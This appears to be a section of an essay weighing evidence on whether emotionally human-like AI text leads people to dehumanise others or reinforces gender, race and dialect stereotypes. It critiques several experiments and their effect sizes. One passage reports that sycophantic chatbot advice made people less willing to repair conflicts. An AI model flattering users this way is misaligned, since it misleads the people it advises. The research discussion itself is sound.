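The fear that people will come to seem machine-like is easier to test. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) propose how this could happen. When an AI system seems able to understand and express emotions, people mentally place it closer to the category of humans. They still think it has less of a mind than a person, so including it among humans lowers their view of humans in general. Kim and McGill call this "assimilation-induced dehumanization". Similarly, earlier researchers found that people who had just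 thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less.

They registered five main experiments in advance and ran them with participants recruited online. The effect size d is a difference measured in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants | More emotional AI | Comparison | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Video of a robot dancing | The same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions: 3.04 v 2.64 out of 7 | 0.38 |
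| 451 | Video of a robot dancing | The same robot doing parkour | Dehumanisation of people: 3.32 v 2.99 out of 7 | 0.32 |
| 651 | Description of a therapy program that responds to emotions | Description of a program that analyses surveys | Dehumanisation of people: 3.12 v 2.86 out of 7 | 0.21 |
| 280 | Article about AI's emotional abilities | Article about AI's emotional limits | Humanness of a typical person: 77.8 v 83.4 out of 100 | 0.27 |
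| 331 | Description of a customer service assistant that adapts to emotions | Description of one that summarises customers' details | Humanness of a human operator: 83.7 v 88.3 out of 100 | 0.23 |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment included tiny sleeping capsules for workers and wristbands that tracked their every movement. To measure dehumanisation in the next two experiments, Kim and McGill asked participants how much people in general were, for instance, "mechanical and cold, like a robot" or lacking in self-restraint, like an animal. The figures for the second experiment cover only participants who read that the robot had fairly ordinary abilities. Others read that it also had X-ray and infrared vision, and among them the effect reversed, with those who saw it dance dehumanising people less (2.83 against 3.16). Seeing a robot that is obviously unlike a person may remind people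 of what they have in common.

The third experiment also included a medical program that was highly intelligent but had no emotional skills. People who read about it dehumanised others no more than those who read about the survey program. A program's apparent feelings therefore seem to affect dehumanisation more than its apparent intelligence, which is relevant to chatbots that express sympathy.

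Two experiments measured choices with real consequences. In one, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card as a possible prize. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In the last experiment, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff. About 37% of those who had read about the emotional assistant donated, compared with 50% of the others.

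The results are in the same direction, but they need independent replication because the effects are small and several only just reach statistical significance. The differences in humanness ratings, for example, have p-values of 0.024 and 0.036, where the usual threshold is 0.05. The top of that scale was a "fully developed, mentally and emotionally mature human", so someone who rated a random stranger 78 may have been thinking of immature adults rather than machines.

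The comparison texts may explain part of the difference too. The article about AI's limits mentioned "intrinsic human empathy", which may have raised readers' opinion of people. Without a neutral article, Kim and McGill cannot separate such a rise from a fall in the other group's opinion, although the third experiment avoids this problem by using a plain survey program. In the donation experiment, people may have thought that staff needed less support if an assistant was already dealing with upset customers. Kim and McGill also propose that seeing AI as more human makes people seem less human, which then affects the final choice, but this appears to account for only a small part of the behaviour. In the gift card experiment, the coefficient for this path was 0.04, against 0.51 for the whole difference.

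The main limitation of *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) for chatbot text is that no participants in its five experiments chatted with an AI system. The paper introduces its results as what happens when people "interact with" such systems, but participants only watched videos or read descriptions. The experiments show how beliefs about AI's emotional abilities can briefly affect judgements of people. Researchers would need to vary a chatbot's replies in real conversations to find out whether "I'm sorry to hear that" has the same effect. Regular users might also react less strongly as the novelty faded, or more strongly with repetition.

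*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports from four studies that people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise also tended to dehumanise others more, and that people who used devices with human-like features tended to do both. These are correlations, so they don't show that the devices changed anyone's attitude.

LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary of Kim and McGill's research, recommends that companies emphasise how AI differs from people and tell customers when they are about to deal with a real person. The experiment with X-ray vision gives the first recommendation some support. Kim and McGill did not test the second, though it is cheap and seems sensible.

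### Whether habits carry over to people

Somebody who gives orders to a chatbot all day might form a lasting habit of speaking to colleagues in the same way. Shneiderman feared this in 1993, when he warned about confusing the treatment of people and machines. Human-like text could make the habit more likely, because giving orders to the chatbot would be more like talking to a person.

Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, put the share of users who are aggressive towards chatbots at about 10%, for instance because they swear when the system makes a mistake. In an experiment with 175 people, neither a human-like nor a non-human-like agent increased frustration or aggression when it worked without errors. The frustration seems to come largely from the errors. Swearing at a faulty chatbot may be no more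 likely to lead people to abuse others than swearing at a printer.

Two longer studies, a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues and a three-week experiment with Replika by Guingrich and Graziano, detected no effect on social health. But someone can feel well connected and still be ruder to waiters, so these results are only weak evidence against the fear that chatbots lead people to treat each other worse.

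The strongest evidence that chatbot use affects how people treat each other is that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. However, that effect probably came from the model agreeing with them, which an impersonal chatbot could also do. Experiments by Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers, but this shows people carrying habits from human interaction over to machines, not the reverse. A better test would have people use a curt or a polite style with a chatbot for several weeks, then have observers who did not know the style rate how they treated a stranger.

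### Stereotypes in a human-like tone

Human-like text might also demean particular groups. One reason for concern is that Cheng and colleagues found links between a human-like tone, femininity and low status. They measured femininity by whether a language model assigned the text a higher probability after "She said" than after "He said". For status, they compared verbs such as "commanded" and "demanded" with verbs such as "pleaded" and "asked".

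Akbulut and colleagues feared that meek, female-sounding voice assistants could strengthen stereotypes about women. A text assistant that apologises, offers to help and rarely refuses an order might do the same, particularly for women in service jobs.

The correlations do not show that this happens, or even that the feminine-sounding replies were the low-status ones. Human-like tone correlates with femininity at 0.47 and with status at −0.80, so the correlation between femininity and status could be anywhere from about −0.91 to +0.15. It is probably negative, but some replies may have sounded feminine while others sounded subservient. The scores also come from GPT-2, so they reflect the associations that model learned from its training text, not how women speak. Cheng and colleagues say they make no claims about how particular individuals talk, and they did not test whether reading such replies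 changes anyone's view of women.

On race, Bender draws on Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who argue that English-speaking culture portrays AI as white because it associates intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. Even ELIZA's typed replies had features of white speakers' language, and according to the 2026 lecture, Apple's voice assistant Siri had no African American voices until 2021, ten years after its release. On this account, an assistant's speech suggests high status, while the HumT scores link a human-like tone with low status. Both can be right, because a chatbot can combine a professional's dialect with a servant's manner, and a developer could change the manner without changing the dialect.

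### When "less human" describes how people talk

Making chatbots sound less human, the obvious remedy, could demean people in another way. DeVrio and colleagues point out that calling emotional language more human implies that unemotional language is less human, and ask what this suggests about people who speak unemotionally. People who write short, literal messages, perhaps because they are autistic or working in a second language, may already have been told they sound like a robot.

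The language people regard as standard is usually that of socially dominant groups, so a developer's idea of neutral text is unlikely to be neutral. In the editing study, participants removed slang, replaced casual phrases with formal ones and corrected grammar to make text less human-like. Some imitated science-fiction robots, changing "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input." If companies widely adopted such edits, people could come to associate formal standard English with machines, and those who naturally write that way might have to prove they are human.

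People with non-standard grammar already risk being mistaken for machines. Participants in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues took bad grammar as a sign of AI. Participants in the editing study instead took errors as a sign of a human writer, and readers who assume this can mistake a person who writes well for a machine.

In the datasets that Cheng and colleagues studied for HumT, the replies people preferred were also less feminine, less warm and higher in status. Training a chatbot on those preferences could reduce the stereotype of the female servant, but it could also train the model to avoid wording associated with women, as if that wording were a fault.

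Developers can avoid some of this by naming the feature they object to instead of calling it "human". For example, they can instruct a model not to claim that it had a childhood, which would be false, or not to plead with users who want to leave, which would put pressure on them. Neither instruction implies anything about people who speak warmly, bluntly or in dialect. The instruction "sound less human" does not specify what to avoid, so the result depends on whose speech the model treats as human.
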